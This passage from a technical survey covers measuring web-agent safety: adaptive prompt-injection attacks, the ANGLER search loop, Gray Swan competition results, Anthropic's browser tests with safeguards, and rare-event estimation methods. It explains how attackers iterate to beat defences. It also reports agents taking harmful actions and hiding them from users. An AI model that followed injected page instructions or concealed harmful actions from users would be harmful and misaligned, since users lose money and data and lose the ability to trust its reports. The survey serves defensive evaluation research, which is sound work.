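Across the six agents, the average gap between generated and archived pages shrinks from 4.7 points to 1.5 when both sets have the same mix of dark pattern types. This is good evidence that generated dark patterns affect agents about as strongly as real ones. For people, the same adjustment widens the gap to nearly seven points, so the generated designs may be harder for people to resist than real ones of the same type.

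The collection of archived pages may lack dark patterns that are especially good at fooling language models, because a model had to detect each pattern before a person confirmed it.

Even if generated sites give the wrong rates, they could still be useful for comparing agents if they rank them in the same order as real sites do. In Cuvin and colleagues' data, GPT-4o was the easiest to mislead on both sets of pages, and the o3 agent was the hardest. The other four agents were within about three points of each other on the archived pages, which is too close to rank them.

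Yuan and colleagues offer a looser comparison. On their benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and GPT-5.2 third. On a separate set of 100 hard browsing tasks, the first two places were the same and GPT-5 came third. Three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and the third model was not the same in both rankings. Gemini 3 Pro also drafted the benchmark's tasks and a Claude model revised them, which could have favoured the two leading agents. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally study the correlation.

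All of these comparisons concern frequent outcomes. A hundred archived pages are enough to check a deception rate of around 70%, but not a catastrophic action rate of one in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about 3,000 independent runs on real sites with no catastrophic actions. Validating a generated test for rare failures could therefore take as much real-world testing as the test was meant to replace.

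## Tests against attackers who adapt to the agent

The faults and deceptive pages described so far don't change in response to the agent, but a real attacker can watch what the agent does, change the page and try again. Tests with an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises its attacks in this way, can find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

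Developers often test a defence against prompt injection on published attacks. Those attacks worked on earlier models, and the developer may have designed the defence with them in mind. A low attack success rate then shows only that the defence stops those attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. The attackers tailored their methods to each defence and had plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

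Two of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues used a standard set of fixed attacks, as few as 1% succeeded. An automated search raised the success rate above 95% for both defences. In an online contest, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

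Adaptive attacks repeat four steps in a loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising, and adjusts how it proposes the next batch. A search algorithm, a language model or a person can run the loop. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't robust if any version of the loop beats it. A failed search doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because it shows only that one attacker with a limited budget found nothing.

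### An adaptive attacker on nine websites

*ANGLER* runs this loop against web agents. The test sites are nine resettable imitations of services such as GitHub, Slack and Walmart, with invented users and content. Each test pairs an ordinary task with a malicious goal that the site makes possible, such as sending an unauthorised message or changing an account setting. Four types of attack add ordinary text, a pop-up, a distracting element or an advert to the page, and a fifth adds text to the user's instruction.

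After each run, three programs called verifiers read the site's stored state. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, another whether the malicious change happened and was still in place at the end, and the third whether the agent undid it. The verifiers avoid the errors that model judges make. However, they count an attack as failed if the agent reversed the change before finishing, even though some harm may already have occurred.

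The search proceeds as follows:

1. The program first tries every workable pairing of task type and attack type a set number of times, because it has no results to learn from yet.
2. It then picks an earlier attack to revise. At first it prefers attacks that succeeded. As results accumulate, it gives more weight to near-misses, in which the malicious change happened but was gone by the end.
3. A small language model rewrites the part that failed. If the agent never saw the injected content, the model changes its position or timing. If the agent saw a button but didn't click it, the model changes the wording or appearance.
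4. A statistical model estimates each candidate's chance of success and chooses one to run, sometimes taking a candidate it is unsure about in order to learn more.
5. The verifiers check the outcome, and the result feeds into the next choice.

For attacks on the page, the estimate in step 4 is a product:

P(success) = P(agent clicks) × P(agent completes the malicious goal, given a click)

Estimating separately how often the agent clicks and how often it then continues along the malicious path gets more information from failed attacks. A run in which the agent clicks but then abandons the path raises the first estimate and lowers the second.

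The researchers compared the adaptive attacker with one that chose at random among the valid attacks. Each attacker had 7,200 runs, with 100 per site against each of eight models. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 20.36% of runs and the random one in 15.24%.

| Model | Random attacker | Adaptive attacker | Agent clicked the injected element (adaptive attacker, page attacks only) |
|---|---|---|---|
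| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 31.7% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 17.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 16.4% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.6% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.8% | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.1% |

This gain is much smaller than the jumps that Nasr and colleagues found. Both attackers drew on the same predefined types of attack, so the random one was already fairly strong, and the test used only 100 runs per site. The adaptive attacker also improved little, from a success rate of 19.8% over the first 50 runs per site to 20.9% over the next 50. Excluding GPT-4o, an old model, lowers the average gain from 5.1 points to 3.6.

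The gain for any single model is uncertain. The researchers ran the whole adaptive test on Qwen3-VL three times, with success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The table uses the first run, which had the highest rate. The random attacker succeeded 11.6% of the time in its only run, so one of the three adaptive runs did worse than random choice. The average gain over the three runs was about one point, compared with three points for the run in the table. Still, the gain was positive for all eight models, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if adapting made no difference.

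The two newest models in the table, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever clicked injected elements, but text added to the user's instruction succeeded against both in about a third of runs. Someone who controls a web page can't edit the user's instruction, so the overall rates for these models probably overstate the risk from hostile pages alone. The success rates also count all malicious goals equally, from opening the wrong page to completing a transaction, so they don't measure how often an agent takes a catastrophic action.

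### A public competition

Programs are still often worse than people at finding attacks, so Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offered $40,000 in prizes to anyone who could make agents do harm through prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Only eight of the 41 scenarios had agents operate a screen, for example to use a booking system or an approval page. In the rest, agents called software tools or wrote code.

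An attempt succeeded if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These are attempt-level rates, the share of all attempts that succeed. They can differ greatly from the scenario-level rate, which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, or 35%. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attempt-level rate depends on how participants spend their time, since reusing a working attack raises it. The scenario-level rate can only rise as attempts are added, so it means little without the number of attempts. For most models, successes grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition,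 with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Counting only the harmful actions that the agent hid lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. For an irreversible payment, the 16% is the better measure of harm, because telling the user afterwards wouldn't bring the money back.

Participants also had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound isn't strict, because better attackers might have succeeded more often.

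Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 models and two others. The 44 of these that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

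### Success after 1, 10 and 15 attempts

Gray Swan had held several more rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan also turns the attacks into a benchmark, so developers can test new models without holding another competition. One version has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. Every scenario involves irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, deleted files or unintended payments.

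Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives the probability that at least one of a number of attack attempts succeeds. For Opus 5, this was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The most robust model from another developer was Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% after 15.

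In its card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results on a larger version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result among other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

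The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between the two versions. The newer version has more attacks, and Anthropic had also started to include cases where a safety classifier (a program that screens requests) passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Developers therefore can't judge progress by comparing new and old models tested on different versions.

People found these attacks by adapting them, but the benchmark is a fixed set that Gray Swan replays on each new model without revision. Anthropic leaves out models that participants attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means every model in the table faced attacks written for other models. Since attacks written for weak models often fail against strong ones, someone attacking Fable 5.1 directly would probably succeed more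 often than these attacks did.

### Anthropic's browser test

The test closest to a web agent's normal work is also in the Opus 5 card. It has 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the attacks. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

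Anthropic ran the test with and without a set of safeguards called auto mode. One part flags page content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The other blocks actions that look dangerous. These are the results for models that reason before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
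|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

If the attempts on Opus 5 were independent, and each had a 3.70% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.037)^10 ≈ 31%

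Successful attacks on Opus 5 were concentrated in a few scenarios. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios (8.5%). In those 11, an average of more than four in ten attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have breached about 40 scenarios. Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern, with 63% of scenarios breached, compared with the 98% expected from independent attempts.

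The clustering also means that the extra attempts add little information. Under the beta-binomial model, the Opus 5 figures imply an intra-cluster correlation of about 0.6, so the 1,290 attempts provide about as much information as 200 independent ones.

Anthropic repeated the test for Fable 5.1 with 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, across ten scenarios, compared with 2.09% across seven scenarios for Opus 5. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came after a classifier had handed the session to an older model, and Anthropic found that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against either model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, though it is more likely than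 earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### What zero breaches can show

By the zero-failure formula, no breaches in 129 scenarios gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Even with no breaches in 129 scenarios, auto mode could still fail in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios. The limit for the later test, with 110 scenarios, is 2.7%. Dividing three by the 1,290 attempts gives 0.23%, but that limit is valid only if the attempts were independent. Anthropic also ran the same 129 scenarios on Opus 5 with reasoning switched off and again found no breaches with auto mode. Because the scenarios were the same, this run adds little evidence about other scenarios.

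The 2.3% limit also assumes that the 129 scenarios resemble a random sample of the situations it is meant to describe. But Anthropic selected them, and there is no list of all strong attacks to sample from, so the result can't be read as a limit for the long tail of websites.

In July Anthropic called the browser test adaptive, but the Fable 5.1 card doesn't use that word for it. According to the card, testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks were developed in a similar way, nobody revised them to get past auto mode, and the zero is evidence only that auto mode stops attacks designed for something else. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of published defences.

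Attack success rates in Anthropic's coding tests depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts in the same scenarios. Adding the safeguard that flags suspicious content cut the rates to 0.39% for the old attacker and 18.21% for the new one, but the new one still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Some requests in these tests went to Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 wasn't responsible for every failure.

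Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios it was tested on. That is reasonable, but a developer who had seen only the first result would have thought the agent far safer against a well-prepared attacker than it was. Anthropic's two cards don't report a comparable attacker for the browser test.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, therefore goes too far, even with its "may". The zero applies to auto mode. With auto mode off, users of Claude Cowork, the product tested, still have the part that flags suspicious content, but neither card gives a browser result for that part alone. According to the same article, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

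### Few attempts, many agents

All of these rates are conditional on the agent meeting an attack, and often a strong one. The probability of a breach on any one page is

P(page contains an attack) × P(attack succeeds, given that the agent meets it)

If one page in 100,000 contained an attack as strong as those in the browser test, an unprotected Opus 5 would be breached once per 2.7 million pages on average. That attack rate is hypothetical, and estimating the real one requires evidence from the live web.

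Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are deliberately hard on the model. The attacker can practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every try. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. An attacker who can send only one email to one company's agent has a chance of success much closer to the first figure.

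Even a low attack success rate can be serious. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate and describes it as a meaningful risk.

An attacker who publishes a web page doesn't need many attempts on any one victim. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that a single page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker can subscribe to the same commercial agent, practise on a private account and publish only the version that works. The competition results suggest that practising on a different model can also help, especially if that model is robust.

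Successful attacks cluster in 11 of the browser test's scenarios, which makes this worse. If 10,000 copies of Opus 5 without safeguards each met one attack chosen at random from the test, about 370 of them (3.70%) would do what the attacker wants. But an attacker who has practised can avoid the scenarios in which nothing worked, which are the ones that keep the average low. If all 10,000 copies met attacks like those in the 11 breached scenarios, where about 43% of attempts succeeded, about 4,300 would do what the attacker wants.

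A page that attacks thousands of agents is also easier to notice than a single email. The developer could block it or add it to the safeguards, and the number of victims would then depend on how many agents had read the page before then. Blocking the page wouldn't help users whose passwords had already leaked or whose payments had already gone through.

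## Estimating small probabilities by targeted sampling

An attacker's search can show that an agent fails on some pages, but not how often users will meet such a failure. Random testing can measure how often, but it takes a very large number of runs if the failure is rare. With targeted sampling, the tester runs dangerous scenarios far more often than users would meet them, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Researchers have estimated failure rates of simulated robots, cars and language models this way, usually with ten to several thousand times fewer runs than random testing needs. A search found no study that applies these methods to web agents.

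### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that an agent in normal use meets scenario x. In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous ones are more common. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure, which corrects for how much more or less often the tester ran that scenario than users would meet it. After n runs, the estimated failure probability is

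P̂ = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a catastrophic action and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs are on payment sites, where 2% of runs end in a catastrophic action, and that the agent never takes such an action elsewhere. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. A tester with 1,000 runs makes half of them on payment sites. Each failure is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because payment sites make up 1% of the agent's normal runs but 50% of the test runs. The 500 runs on payment sites should produce about ten failures, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0002, with a typical error of about 31%. Random testing would need about 50,000 runs to be as precise, and 1,000 random runs would have an 82% chance of producing no failures.

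Suppose the agent also fails once in 5,000 runs on ordinary sites, which nearly doubles the true failure rate. The tester makes only 500 runs on ordinary sites, so there is a 90% chance that none of them fails and the estimate stays near 0.0002. If one fails, that failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, about a hundred times that of a failure on a payment site. The estimate jumps to about 0.0022, more than five times the true rate.

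The estimate would still be unbiased, meaning that its average over many such tests would be correct. But most individual tests would give a figure that is too low, and the tester would have no warning, because the ten failures on payment sites make the estimate look precise. In this case the targeted test is no more precise than a random one. If the tester left out ordinary sites, no number of runs would correct the error. So q has to assign a nonzero probability to every scenario in which the agent could fail.

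*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) derives the best q for an agent that may behave differently each time, which is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the failure probability in scenario x. In the example with both kinds of failure, the tester would use this q to make only 9% of the runs on payment sites, and would need about 40% fewer runs than with random testing. Importance sampling therefore saves many runs only if failures are concentrated in a small part of the scenarios the agent meets.

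### Simulated robots and driverless cars

Uesato and colleagues tested one agent that drove a simulated car and another that kept a simulated human body standing. The second agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a program to learn what causes the falls. They therefore trained a predictor on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. They used the predictor to choose starting conditions likely to lead to failure.

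| | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, standing | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. The saving is much smaller than for finding a failure because a search can stop at the first weak spot, while an estimate has to cover all of them. Even if a search is thousands of times faster than random testing, developers shouldn't expect the same gain in measuring risk.

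The method assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final version. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

Guided testing also helps in choosing between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the standing agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them after 500,000 episodes, so it couldn't rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have chosen.

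In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to the traffic around a driverless car. The other cars mostly drive as people do, based on recorded traffic. At critical moments, a trained program may make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. For every manoeuvre, the researchers know how likely it is in normal traffic and how likely it was in the test. The weight of a whole drive is the product of these ratios:

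W = Π P(manoeuvre k | traffic) / q(manoeuvre k | traffic)

In one simulated highway test, the car crashed in about three of every 1,000 drives under targeted sampling, compared with about 1.6 in ten million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two rates matched. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was about 940 times for 25-kilometre drives and about 2,400 times at a simulated roundabout.

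Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million for direct testing, which is more than 100,000 times as many. They checked the highway simulation against 234 million ordinary simulated drives, but nobody could do that with a real car, so it is less certain that the 117 tests covered every important type of crash.

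A test that provokes more failures doesn't necessarily estimate their rate more accurately. When Feng and colleagues trained the program differently, crashes became more common during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton asked how often random text of a certain kind, such as strings of Spanish words, would make the model choose a particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

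Importance sampling gave the best estimates, outperforming methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolate to the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one of those methods can be biased because it treats uncorrelated parts of that activity as independent.

But importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would almost certainly estimate the probability of that code as zero, even though the true probability is easy to calculate. It would also wrongly estimate the probability of a web agent's failure as zero if no search could find an input that triggers it.

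A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with one attempt at each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% with 10,000 attempts at each.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity towards compliance. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. They could also mix in the original model's probabilities so that every answer it could give remained possible. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10–20 times fewer samples.

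An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was five in a trillion, but the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial agents. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers and left agents to future work.

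Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, are more directly motivated by agent failures, such as an agent deleting a production database. They train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then weight its outputs in the same way. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But most of the events were a chosen token appearing in a short text from one of two small models.

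Long runs make this approach harder, because the weight is a product over every token the model writes. Suppose the altered model gives each token in a failing run 1% less probability than the original does. After 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000, and a single run with that weight could dominate the estimate.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid these products by leaving the model unaltered. They pause it at intervals, make extra copies of partial answers that seem likely to end badly, and drop some of the others. Each group of similar partial answers keeps the same total weight, however many copies it contains. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if they guess poorly which answers will end badly, although poor guesses make it less precise.

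### Subset simulation

Importance sampling works best if the tester already has a good idea of where the agent fails. Subset simulation looks for the dangerous scenarios during the test. Engineers have used it for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. It treats a rare event F as the last in a series of increasingly severe events, F₁, F₂ and so on, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

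P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

In a hypothetical test, the severity score is the amount an agent spends without permission, and a loss of $1,000 or more is catastrophic. The tester uses 200 runs at each level:

1. Run the agent on 200 random scenarios. The worst 20 runs lose at least $5, so $5 becomes the first threshold.
2. Make small changes to those 20 scenarios and run the agent again. If the loss is still at least $5, keep the new version, and otherwise count the old one again. Continue until there are 200 runs at this level. The worst 20 lose at least $40.
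3. Repeat from the $40 threshold. The worst 20 runs lose at least $300.
4. Repeat from the $300 threshold. This time 60 of the 200 runs, or 30%, lose at least $1,000.

The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. The tester also has to accept changes at rates that reflect how common each scenario is. Otherwise, the test drifts towards strange sites that users never visit.

This takes 740 new runs, because 20 runs carry over to each later level. Direct sampling would need about 13,000 runs for a typical error of 50%. The error of the subset estimate would be about 38% if all runs within a level were independent, but many start from the same few scenarios. If this halves the effective number of runs after the first level, the error is also about 50%, still with about 18 times fewer runs than direct sampling. At 57 cents to $5.37 per run, the range of agent costs on Online-Mind2Web,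 the test would cost about $400 to $4,000 instead of $7,600 to $72,000.

Subset simulation saves more samples as the event becomes rarer, because each further factor of ten adds only one level. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million direct samples, while subset simulation needs roughly 100,000 samples.

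The method depends on severe failures developing from milder ones. An agent that overspends a little on some sites may overspend a lot on similar ones, but one that deletes an account by clicking "Continue" may give no warning first. If most catastrophic actions are like that, the tester will probably discard the scenarios that lead to them in the first round of selection. Uesato and colleagues decided against subset simulation because their agents either failed or didn't, with nothing in between. Yang and colleagues make the same point about an agent that deletes important data.

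Wang and colleagues try to learn a suitable score by using the internal activity of a safety classifier to measure how close a conversation is to known failures. They used this score to estimate how often a chatbot would break its safety rules if a given fraction of its users were attackers. For fractions of at least one in 1,000, the average error was 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Building the score requires labelled examples of failures, and a developer may have very few for catastrophic actions.

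### RARETRAP: excessive output from twelve models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) used subset simulation on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only prompts and responses, so it works on models whose weights are private.

The two severity scores are the number of tokens the model writes and a measure of repetition from 0 (none) to 1. A response usually counts as excessive at 20,000 tokens or more, and the repetition threshold is 0.99. Both scores rise gradually, as subset simulation requires.

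The tester also needs a distribution of prompts. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and converts them, through the vocabulary of a small language model, into a prompt of 40 tokens. Anyone who uses the same conversion gets the same distribution, so it provides a common reference for comparing models. These are some of the estimates for excessive length with prompts based on the small model Qwen3-0.6B:

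| Model | Estimated probability | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost the same form as the worked example, with three cuts of 10%, after which 33.5% of responses reached the target. The thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and finally 20,000 tokens.

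The abstract's figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" applies only where at least a tenth of the responses were excessive. In those cases, Eshra and colleagues simply counted the excessive responses. The rarer events took 1,900 to 3,700 responses.

They warn that the results are not estimates of how often models do this in deployment. The prompts are random combinations of tokens, which few users would type. Basing the prompts on a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Claude's provider also blocked 73% of the original prompts with a safety filter, so the figure for Claude partly reflects the filter.

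Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases, and the averages of repeated runs fell within the 95% confidence intervals from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The study therefore supports using subset simulation on a commercial model for moderately rare behaviour with a smooth score. However, both behaviours it measured are much easier to score than a harmful action on a website.

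### What a test of web agents would need

The tester first needs an explicit distribution over sites and tasks. Feng and colleagues could use large records of normal driving, but nobody has published comparable data on the sites and tasks web agents encounter. Without such data, a tester could still compare agents on an artificial distribution, as RARETRAP does for language models, but couldn't say how often users would suffer a loss.

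The severity score has to distinguish between harmless runs by how close they came to causing harm. If 99.95% of runs score zero, as with the hypothetical Agent B, the worst 10% are nearly all zeros and the first cut of a subset simulation is meaningless. The score could give partial credit for near-misses, such as entering the wrong bank details and then correcting them. *ANGLER* already uses near-misses to guide its search for attacks.

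Errors in the score matter more in subset simulation than in ordinary testing, because the tester keeps selecting the runs that score highest. If the true rate of catastrophic actions is one in 10,000 and a model judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, the estimate will be about 11 times too high. People could correct this by checking the runs that reach the target, and the worked example had only 60 of them. But this check wouldn't recover dangerous scenarios that the judge had scored too low at an earlier level.

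Sites must also be resettable, because the tester repeats scenarios with small changes. This rules out live sites.

To use importance sampling, the tester must know how likely each scenario is under both p and q. Searches for failures, like those by *ANGLER* and by Jones and colleagues, usually don't record these probabilities, so their success rates can't be converted into failure probabilities, however many failures they find. If the tester alters the agent instead of the site, the importance weight depends only on how likely the original and altered agents were to take the same actions. The site's own probabilities cancel out because it responds to a given action in the same way whichever agent took it.

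### A proposed test on generated sites

The following design is a proposal that combines these methods with a site generator. The generator would build each site from a list of features whose frequencies the tester sets. It would start from frequencies measured on a random sample of real sites, then make the dangerous features more common. The frequencies in this table are invented:

| Feature | Share of real sites | Share of test sites | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
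|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing markup on a control | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Irreversible action without a warning | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| Server confirms a change it hasn't saved | 0.1% | 25% | 0.004 | 1.33 |

If the features occur independently, a site's weight is the product of its three entries. A site with all three features has a weight of 0.000032, and one with none has a weight of 4.7. In a test of 10,000 runs, a failure on the first site would add about three in a billion to the estimated failure rate and a failure on the second would add about one in 2,000, so one failure on a site with none of the features could outweigh thousands of failures on sites with all three.

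To limit this problem, the tester could draw half of the sites at their real frequencies and half at the altered ones. The combined q(x) is then at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2. The tester needs at most about twice as many runs as with the better of the two distributions alone.

The copying method of Liu and colleagues could handle the agent's own randomness. For example, if an agent reaches a payment page with the wrong amount filled in, the tester would save the state of the site and the agent, continue from that point ten times, and give each continuation a tenth of the original weight. If the agent pays the wrong amount in one continuation and corrects it in the other nine, the run counts as a tenth of a failure. A single continuation would probably have missed this failure. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on text, not on websites.

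A developer could use failures of earlier versions of the agent to decide which features to make more common, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated agents. Before relying on the estimates for very rare failures, the developer should compare them with random sampling from the same generator at a failure rate high enough for both methods to measure. For example, if the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, 20,000 random runs would give about 20 failures and an estimate with a typical error of 22%.

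That comparison would test the statistics but not the feature frequencies. In a random sample of 5,000 real sites, a feature present on 0.1% of sites would appear about five times, so its measured frequency would typically be off by 45%. If the true frequency is twice the measured one, failures that depend on the feature should count about twice as much in the estimate. The features are also unlikely to be independent, since a site with poor markup may well lack warnings too. The tester would have to measure how often features occur together, which takes a larger sample.

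When attackers adapt, p isn't fixed, because their pages keep changing. A tester could assume different fractions of hostile pages and report the failure rate for each, as Wang and colleagues do with hostile users. This would show how the risk varies with the frequency of attacks, but the tester would have to update the results whenever attackers found a better attack.

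## Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

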